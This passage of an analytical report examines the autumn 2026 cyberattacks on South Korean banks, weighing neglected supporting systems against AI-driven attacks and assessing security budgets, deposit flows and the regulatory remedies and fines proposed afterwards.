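These explanations are plausible and fit the way the intruders got into other banks, but they come from the banks themselves, and nobody had tested them. Han asked the FSS to verify how much protection the two measures had given before it recommended them to other firms, and Lee promised to look into it personally. Until the FSS does, these explanations are better supported than the claim that Xint protected Woori, but only because someone has described how the two measures would have stopped the intruder.

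### Main services and supporting systems

The most likely reason the July programmes made so little visible difference is that banks concentrated on their main services, while the attacker targeted other systems. In its 1 November investigation, ETNews reported that the sector guarded its core systems closely but left systems linked to partner companies off its lists or rarely checked them. The worst-managed systems were those that had been running for years. Lee Ki-hyuk, the Chung-Ang University professor, said that firms had too many servers to check in a short time, and called for more staff and money so that checks could run continuously.

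This matters more than the quality of the tool. Suppose a bank has 200 websites that outsiders can reach, each with one serious flaw. The bank tests 150 of them with a tool that finds 90% of the flaws, and repairs every flaw the tool finds.

| Change | Flaws left for an intruder |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| A perfect tool on the same 150 sites | 50 |
| The same 90% tool on all 200 sites | 20 |

An intruder who uses an AI agent to try every site will eventually reach the 50 untested ones. Kim Hwan-kuk, a professor of information security at Kookmin University, compared them to small ports, telling iNews24 that a country can guard a gateway like Incheon Airport thoroughly but struggles to watch every small port.

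The banks' actions after the breaches support this explanation. On 6 October iNews24 reported that they were extending their checks beyond customers' internet and mobile banking to the systems that employees and loan agents use. Hana said it was working towards using AI-based tools to examine its externally exposed services. It had announced in July a framework for applying AI across its security work, so this suggests that it was not yet using the framework to examine those services, or at least not all of them.

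Shinhan's case is more complicated because the bank had already looked for this type of weakness. In 2024 the FSS asked Shinhan to check whether anyone could bypass the authentication in its identity-verification service, and Shinhan reported that it had done so and taken action, according to Financial News. Two years later an intruder bypassed the authentication on a simplified inquiry service for loan agents, which had lighter checks than internet banking. The intruder obtained records by repeatedly entering values such as customer numbers, a method similar to changing the number in the loan website's address.

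The 2024 check may have covered a different service, or a later update may have brought the weakness back. Either would fit the coverage explanation. Alternatively, Shinhan may have examined the inquiry service but repaired it inadequately, in which case the problem was the quality of its work. Other banks do not publish such details in their security disclosures, so outsiders cannot tell whether those banks had received the same warning.

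Official checks found similar weaknesses across the sector, but they are of limited use for judging the large banks. By 8 October, 555 financial firms had gone through a 12-item checklist, and 130 of them, or 23.4%, fell short. The main failings that 임 and 도 reported were:

- missing security updates
- old equipment and systems that their makers no longer supported
- no round-the-clock monitoring
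- weak authentication and access control on systems that outsiders could reach

The last of these is the most relevant to the autumn attacks, but the published results did not give a separate count for it or show how many of the 16 firms breached by then were among the 130. Problems were more common at payment companies and online lending platforms than elsewhere. The firms had also checked themselves, so they would not have reported missing password checks on servers they had forgotten about. Han therefore asked for proof that the other 425 were sound, and Lee Chan-jin said he had ordered a new survey of every exposed system. A wider inspection of about 580 firms was due to run until the end of the year, according to *한달 새 37곳 뚫렸다···금융당국, 全 금융권 '보안·내부통제' 점검* (김, 2026).

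### Did the banks spend too little?

Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security in 2025, Park reported. Hana spent 53.0 billion won, KB Kookmin 39.3 billion and Shinhan 31.7 billion, according to FSS data (김 (2026), in *보안에 1200억 쏟은 KB·신한·하나···고객정보는 뚫렸다*).

The banks' public disclosures to the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) give different amounts, probably because they define security spending differently. KB Kookmin reported 43.3 billion won, Hana 37.2 billion, Shinhan 36.9 billion and Woori 36.4 billion. Woori, the only one of the four to confirm that it had no leak, spent the least by this measure. It devoted the largest share of its IT budget to security, at 9.1%, but Hana lost data with a share of 9.0%. Shinhan's share was the smallest, at just under 8%.

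Critics quoted in Segye Ilbo's *AI 서비스만 몰두, 보안망 투자는 뒷전* (2026) called the breaches foreseeable. The newspaper reported that banks had competed to launch AI chatbots and financial assistants while cutting security investment. Combined security spending at KB Kookmin, Shinhan and Woori, the three banks with comparable figures, fell 5.9% in 2025 to 116.6 billion won, according to 예. But KB Kookmin lost data despite raising its spending, while Woori spent less and confirmed no leak. A banking official told 예 that spending varies because banks do not carry out major upgrades every year.

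예 contrasted the fall in spending with a 20% rise in the number of flaws that penetration tests found at 20 banks. Much of that rise came from extra testing, as the banks ran 13% more tests in 2025. The average test found 10.6 flaws, up from 10.0, so the figures do not show that the banks' systems had become much weaker.

These totals show that the large banks spent more than a token amount on security, but not how much went to supporting systems. A bank could spend 40 billion won almost entirely on its core network and leave the loan agents' website with an old login page, so the totals can't be used to judge whether the banks spent the money in the right places.

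### Too little AI, or too little ordinary security?

Korean experts and officials disagreed about what had gone wrong. Choi Byung-ho thought people could no longer keep up. Choi said an AI agent can survey the whole financial sector, as if calculating an entire Go board, and then pick the weakest point. Banks therefore need AI that analyses behaviour and responds at once, Choi argued. Park Choon-sik, a former head of South Korea's National Security Research Institute, acknowledged that firms had managed their systems poorly but considered the speed and precision of AI attacks the bigger change.

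Kim Hwan-kuk disagreed, saying that automated tools had found old blind spots faster and that the phrase "AI hacking" misleads people into thinking advanced technology had beaten good defences. Han Byung-do, the ruling party's floor leader, said on 20 October that the banks could not blame AI for everything, iNews24 reported. Han accused them of leaving known flaws unrepaired, taking more than three days to tell their chief executives about warning signs, and in some cases cutting security budgets.

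The financial authorities accepted parts of both arguments. FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon told the National Assembly that the government's early response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas" (reported by Lee). In the same hearing, he said that only AI could stop AI. Shin Jin-chang, the FSC's secretary general, was more direct about the firms, calling it very painful that some had neglected the basics despite repeated orders to check their systems. Financial News had already suggested that the authorities might share the blame, because they had relied on spoken warnings and on firms correcting themselves.

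The two diagnoses lead to different expectations, which can be compared with the record.

| | If the main cause was too little AI | If the main cause was neglect of ordinary security | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses used | New or very hard to find | Familiar types in poorly watched places | Mostly familiar types, in supporting systems |
| Banks that escaped | Those with the most AI | Those with strict logins and few exposed systems | Woori fits both; NongHyup fits only the second |
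| Time to react | Minutes | Long enough for staff to act | At least two days at KB Kookmin |

KB Kookmin's case is the clearest evidence about speed. *10월 해킹 대란이 남긴 질문* (오, 2026) reports that ruling-party lawmaker Kim Yong-man told the National Assembly the bank had noticed the attacker's first access on 27 September. Staff took it for routine abnormal traffic and only blocked the IP address. On 29 September the attacker returned through an address in Vietnam. AI monitoring might have connected the two visits, but an analyst with two days to investigate could have done the same. The bank could also have warned others, and 오 reported criticism that firms had not shared such information in time.

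Han Byung-do's charge about unrepaired flaws fits the evidence less well. Penetration tests at the 20 banks found 3,825 flaws between 2022 and 2025, and the banks had repaired all but three by August 2026, according to FSS data in *은행 매년 취약점 1000건 발생* (서 and 박, 2026). All three were at special-purpose banks, so none was at Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana or BNK Busan. At least one bank could not repair its flaws without shutting down or replacing a whole system, and was monitoring them closely in the meantime. Another 106 flaws found in 2026 were still open, including one that could have let an intruder in. But the older figures suggest that the banks usually repaired the flaws they found. Their larger failing was probably that they did not test every system, and the figures exclude any flaws in untested systems.

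Neglect of ordinary security therefore seems the better explanation for why the break-ins succeeded. Registering devices, checking who may open each record, and keeping a complete list of exposed systems would have blocked or limited most of the intrusions that firms have described. The attacker apparently needed neither great skill nor one of the most powerful models. The evidence is weaker for smaller firms, some of which have disclosed little about how the intruders got in.

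AI probably explains why so many firms lost data within a few weeks. Neglect does not, since many of the weak systems had been running for years. Segye Ilbo reported that hackers used to avoid financial firms because an attack cost too much for its small chance of success, and that agents made it cheap to try all of them. If that is right, a bank could once rely on nobody bothering to examine an obscure, poorly protected website, but by September 2026 an attacker could have an agent do it.

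## Which remedies followed, and do they fit the way the attackers got in?

The new rules address the main weakness, which was systems that nobody had checked. In November the FSC announced that every financial firm would have to find and list all its IT systems. Remedies for slow repairs, suppliers' software and customers' losses had made less progress, and by 8 December a bill to raise the maximum fine had stalled twice in the National Assembly.

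### Did customers pull their money out?

Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell 3% at the five largest banks between 30 September and 11 October, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. Park presented this as a sign of shaken confidence, but deposits had fallen just as fast in July, before any of the breaches. The five banks lost 56.4 trillion won in demand deposits that month (임, 2026, *금리상승기 예금으로 몰리는 뭉칫돈…5대은행, 한달새 42조↑*), or about 1.8 trillion won a day, the same daily rate as in October.

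The July fall happened because the central bank raised its main interest rate, banks offered more interest on fixed-term deposits, and customers moved their money into them. This shift cannot explain the fall in the first 11 days of October, because fixed-term deposits at the five banks also fell, by 2.7 trillion won.

But fixed-term deposits soon recovered. By 22 October they had risen by about 11 trillion won over the month, as money that had gone into shares earlier in the year came back (송, 2026, *집값 상승·‘빚투’에 10월 가계대출 2.6조 늘어… 은행 예금 11조 ↑*). Deposits across all Korean banks also rose in October (문, 2026, *10월 은행 가계대출 5조원 증가···기타대출 3개월 만에 늘어*). Banks had to pay more for some of this money; 이데일리 reported on 14 October that they were raising three-month rates to 3% or more and offering up to 4% on special deposits.

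Companies may account for part of the October fall. They held 36% of won deposits in August and can move large sums quickly, according to a Korea Institute of Finance analysis reported in *은행 기업예금 17.6% 급증…자금 유출 위험 대비해야* (임, 2026). Their balances may also have been temporarily high on 30 September because the quarter ended that day. The press reports do not compare the fall with the same days in earlier years, so they do not show how much of it was seasonal.

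The deposit figures also combine the five banks. If customers were leaving because of the breaches, Shinhan should have lost a larger share of its deposits than Woori or NongHyup, neither of which confirmed a leak. The breaches are a plausible cause of some of the fall, but without figures for each bank, nobody has shown that they caused most of it.

### What the banks promised

On 19 October the chief executives of the five banks promised the National Assembly more security staff, bigger budgets and wider use of AI. They also said they would actively compensate customers, 류 reported. A reporter who covered the hearing wrote in an iNews24 column that the promises mostly repeated measures the banks had already announced, and that lawmakers had obtained no deadlines or standards for compensation.

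The budget promises are the easiest to check. The table combines figures from *Major banks plan bigger cybersecurity budgets for 2027* (Lee, Park and Jun, 2026).

| Bank | 2026 security budget (billion won) | 2027 plan (billion won) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | 40.6 | 115 | 183% |
| Hana | About 64 (estimate) | 100.1 | About 57% |
| Woori | 61.6 | 76.3 | 24% |
| KB Kookmin | 86.1 | More than 100, not final | At least 16% |
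| NH NongHyup | About 83 (estimate) | About 100, under consideration | About 20% |

The estimate for Hana assumes that the 31.8 billion won Lee reported was the bank's allocation for the first half of the year. That fits Jun's report that Hana planned an increase of more than 50%. The estimate for NongHyup is calculated backwards from that bank's planned increase.

A bigger security budget helps only if the bank spends it. KB Kookmin expected to spend only 60% of its 2026 budget. At that rate, a 2027 budget of 100 billion won would lead to about 60 billion won of spending, well below the bank's 2026 budget. The five banks and the three internet-only banks also underspent as a group, using 69% of their combined security budgets in 2025, down from 74.5% in 2023, according to 이 (2026), in *5대 은행장, 4년 만에 국감 증인 동시 출석…해킹 사고·보안 투자 도마*.

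Staff shortages may be one reason. KB Kookmin had 17 dedicated security specialists among 1,673 IT employees, or 1%, compared with about 6% at Shinhan and Woori. KB Kookmin's chief information security officer held five posts, including one for the New York branch. Woori was considering expanding its specialist workforce by at least 10%. Park reported no such figure for the other banks.

The banks' plans for AI vary in how well they fit the attacks:

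- Woori was using Xint together with tools it had developed itself. Park named no other bank that had adopted Xint.
- Hana was working on automated penetration testing and on systems that respond to attacks on servers and devices in real time.
- KB Kookmin was testing AI defences from several security companies, and its own ethical hackers were checking how those defences coped with different AI-driven attacks.
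- NongHyup planned to introduce an AI red-teaming system in the second half of 2027.

NongHyup's system is the least relevant to the breaches, because it will look for flaws in the bank's AI models, data and services, while the attackers got in through ordinary websites and work systems. It is still useful for a bank putting AI into its products.

Hana's plan for real-time response addresses the slow detection that came to light at the hearing. Shinhan took 15 hours and 26 minutes to notice it was under attack, and Hana took 41 hours and 44 minutes, according to a lawmaker's figures reported in 임 (2026), *4년 만에 모인 5대 은행장…해킹 사과·이자 장사 해명 '진땀'*. An intruder copying one record a second would need about seven hours to take as many records as Shinhan lost.

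By December there was some evidence that the banks had kept their promises. Shinhan, Hana and Woori had given figures for their 2027 budgets, although nobody will know how much they actually spend until the end of that year. Banks were also more willing to take a risky service offline. Jun reported that some suspended services to deal with a serious flaw that emerged in October in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

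The banks offered to compensate customers who suffered losses, but none of the five appears to have published a standard for such payments by early December. Few victims of phone fraud could trace their losses to a bank's breach, and Han Byung-do said that many customers did not know their data had leaked. He wanted the banks to run the whole compensation process, from the first report to the payment, iNews24 reported.

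### What the government ordered

On 4 October President Lee Jae Myung ordered an investigation and told officials to devise countermeasures, as Lee reported. The FSC held an emergency meeting the same day. It told firms to block all outside access that their work did not require, and warned that it would hold them strictly responsible if they were breached by an attack it had already shared information about, according to ETNews.

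The authorities also sent about 500 firms the 12-item checklist and the attackers' IP addresses. Banks and card companies had until 6 October to complete the checklist, and other firms had until 8 October, according to *해킹 비상 한국, 이제 시작"...보안전문가들 CSF 구축 등 해법 제시* (방, 2026). A few days is enough time to block a list of addresses, but hardly enough for a large bank to find servers it has forgotten.

The consumer alert of 6 October was at the "caution" level and came with a month of extra work against fraud (Jun, 2026, *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*). The authorities later extended the extra work to the end of the year.

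Break-ins continued after the first orders. On 5 November FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon complained that many of them still exploited neglected supporting systems, and that some financial groups had suffered a second breach because they had not prepared properly after the first. 도 (2026), in *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"⋯금융권 연쇄 해킹에 경영진 정조준*, reported the measures he announced:

- About 580 firms would check every point at which outsiders can reach their systems, and record what they examined and how they reached their conclusions.
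- FSS and FSI staff would visit firms whose checks were poor or turned up serious flaws.
- Firms would cut unnecessary outside connections at once, and chief executives would answer for the rest.
- Firms would share signs of an attack with the whole sector in real time.
- Smaller firms would get a "one-stop AI defence service" that continuously looks for flaws and suggests repairs.

The sector-wide check gave firms until the end of November to inspect the systems on their lists and until the end of December to inspect unlisted ones (조, 2026, *'금융권 47.3만건 유출'...이억원 "보안부실은 경영실패...경영진 책임 묻겠다*). The second stage matters more for preventing a repeat of the autumn attacks, but by its deadline an attacker would have had three months since the first disclosures to keep looking for those unlisted systems.

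On 18 November the FSC announced lasting changes to its rules. All firms under the electronic finance law would have to find and list every IT asset they own, and large firms would have to check for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once, according to 류 (2026), in *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에*. "Large" means at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 regular employees. If new flaws appear evenly through the year, the second check cuts the average wait for a check from six months to three, but an attacker with an AI agent can look for flaws every day.

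### Should banks pay bigger fines?

The proposal to fine hacked firms a share of their sales predates the breaches. In June a government-backed ombudsman for foreign investors warned that it would fall most heavily on foreign financial companies with large sales, according to 박 (2026), in *금융권 개인정보 유출, 매출 3% 과징금” 법안에 글로벌도 우려*. The autumn attacks gave the proposal new support. On 3 November FSS governor Lee Chan-jin backed fines of 3% of sales for firms that neglect basic controls or leave known flaws unfixed, according to 성 (2026), in *이찬진, 금융사 '해킹' CEO 책임 강조⋯'매출 3%' 과징금 추진*.

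The maximum fine is currently 5 billion won. A bill from Yoo Dong-soo, a ruling-party lawmaker, would raise it to 3% of total sales. For KB Financial Group, that could mean 2.44 trillion won, 488 times the present limit, according to *금융사 해킹 때 ‘매출 3% 과징금’… 면책 이견에 또 불발* (김 and 서, 2026). The financial authorities argue that present penalties are too weak to make firms invest before an attack. KB Kookmin's budget gives this view some support, since the bank expected to leave about 34 billion won unspent in 2026, nearly seven times the current maximum fine.

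A National Assembly subcommittee failed to agree on the bill on 24 November (전, 2026, *국회 정무위, 해킹 금융사 '매출 3% 과징금' 법안 결론 못 내…내달 재논의*) and again on 8 December. One dispute is whether to base fines on a company's total sales or only on related sales. The ruling Democratic Party wants to use total sales, while the opposition People Power Party fears excessive fines (이데일리, 2026, *금융사 해킹 과징금 3% 전금법…전체 매출 vs 관련 매출*). For a breach of the loan website, related sales might mean income from loans that agents arranged, a small part of what a large bank earns. An industry official told 김 and 서 that "sales" is an awkward measure for a financial company and questioned whether operating revenue was a suitable substitute.

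The other dispute is about when a firm should be exempt from a fine. Suppose the bank with the loan website carries out every security measure the FSC requires but still misses the flaw that exposes other agents' customers. A rival bill from Kim Yong-min, also of the ruling party, would exempt the bank. Under Yoo's bill, the FSC could still fine it if it decided that a careful manager would have found the flaw. Kim's bill makes fines more predictable, but a bank could satisfy it by completing a checklist. Yoo's gives banks a reason to do more than that, though some lawmakers objected to giving officials so much discretion over fines that could exceed a trillion won.

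Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, thinks fines do not address the problem. He told Lee that hacked companies "are victims, too", that their skills and budgets vary widely, and that they cannot hold off increasingly sophisticated AI attacks alone. He proposed that the presidential office lead a task force of the intelligence service and the science and trade ministries to build a shared Korean security platform. The platform would use AI to monitor users' behaviour and adjust their access in real time.

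On the loan website, such a platform could detect a loan agent's account opening thousands of applications and block the account, even if the intruder had the right password. It could not protect a website the bank had forgotten to connect. The government has not announced a platform like this. The FSC's taskforce on replacing network separation includes some of the same agencies, but the presidential office does not lead it.

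Lim's argument is more convincing for small firms than for large banks. A savings bank with six security employees cannot watch its systems day and night, and a fine would not give it the staff to do so. But a large bank can list its websites and require registered devices without help from the state, and attackers mostly got into large banks because such ordinary measures were missing. Fines and shared defences are also compatible, and the FSC plans to use both.

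Heavy fines could make banks less honest, because a bank that may lose hundreds of billions of won has a reason to search its logs less thoroughly or report a smaller loss. To avoid this, Kim Seung-joo, a professor at Korea University, suggested a temporary "safe harbour". Organisations that found and reported their own old weaknesses and submitted a repair plan would face reduced or suspended penalties, 방 reported. Lee Eog-weon took a similar but less specific position on 5 November, saying the FSC would give firms credit for finding flaws voluntarily and punish those that knew of a risk and ignored it.

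Fines go to the state, so lawmakers were also considering what customers should receive. One bill would raise the maximum statutory damages for a data leak from 3 million to 5 million won per person. Courts can award statutory damages without proof of the exact loss, which would help when a fraud is hard to trace to a particular breach. If all of the roughly 25,700 affected Shinhan customers sued and received the present maximum, the bank would owe about 77 billion won, or 15 times the largest current fine. But few customers usually sue, and courts can award less.

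The FSC also planned a law to make financial firms cover part of customers' voice-phishing losses even when the firm was not at fault. Customers would no longer need to show which company had leaked their data. The law would also give every bank a reason to stop suspicious transfers, including banks that had not been breached.

### Which weaknesses remain open?

The table compares the main remedies with the weaknesses the attackers used.

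| Weakness | Main remedy | Position in early December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting systems that nobody tested | A full list of IT assets and a check of unlisted systems | Rule announced; check due by the end of December | Firms may overlook the same systems again |
| Weak login and access checks | An order to look for missing or bypassable authentication and cut needless connections | In force since October | A user with a valid login may still be able to open other people's records |
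| Slow detection | Real-time sharing of attack information | Planned | Too few specialists to act on warnings |
| Slow repair | Charges for ignoring an order to repair | In the stalled bill | The charge is small |
| Contractors and suppliers | Wider checks that include insurance agencies and lenders | Announced in November | Flaws in suppliers' software |

The asset list best fits the way the attackers got in. Park Se-jun, the chief executive of Theori, which sells security tests, argued that banks could no longer concentrate on their main services. Kim Seung-joo said that firms should rank flaws by risk and repair the worst first. A bank can follow both pieces of advice by looking for flaws everywhere and then repairing them in order of risk.

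However, a firm that compiles its own list can leave out servers it has forgotten. To find them, it can search the internet for its own addresses, as an attacker would, and compare the results with its list. The FSS and FSI could do the same for small firms and send inspectors to those whose lists don't match the results.

The order on authentication fits Shinhan's breach, in which the intruder got around the login. A bank that followed it would still miss a flaw like the loan website's, which lies in what users can reach after logging in normally. To find that kind of flaw, a bank needs to run the test with two agents' accounts on every supporting system.

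The remedy for slow repairs is the weakest. Yoo's bill would allow a charge of up to 50 million won, about $37,000, on a firm that ignored an order to fix a flaw, but rebuilding an old system could cost a bank far more. A 3% fine after a breach would be a stronger incentive, but it depends on the same stalled bill. Lee Eog-weon said removing a risk matters more than checking for it, but none of the measures announced by early December set a general deadline for repairs.

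The wider checks cover some of the outside companies that sell a firm's products, which matters because attackers can get in through them. But the checks might not have prevented the breach at Yegaram, which suspected a flaw in a supplier's software. A savings bank may not have the source code to look for such a flaw. It needs a contract that requires the supplier to report and fix flaws quickly, and a way to keep working if it has to switch the software off.

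Financial groups also remain exposed through their smaller companies, even though the FSC asked them in June to protect every subsidiary. The breach at Hana Savings Bank became public almost two months after the attack on Hana Bank. Hana Bank's larger budget for 2027 may not pay for the savings bank's security.
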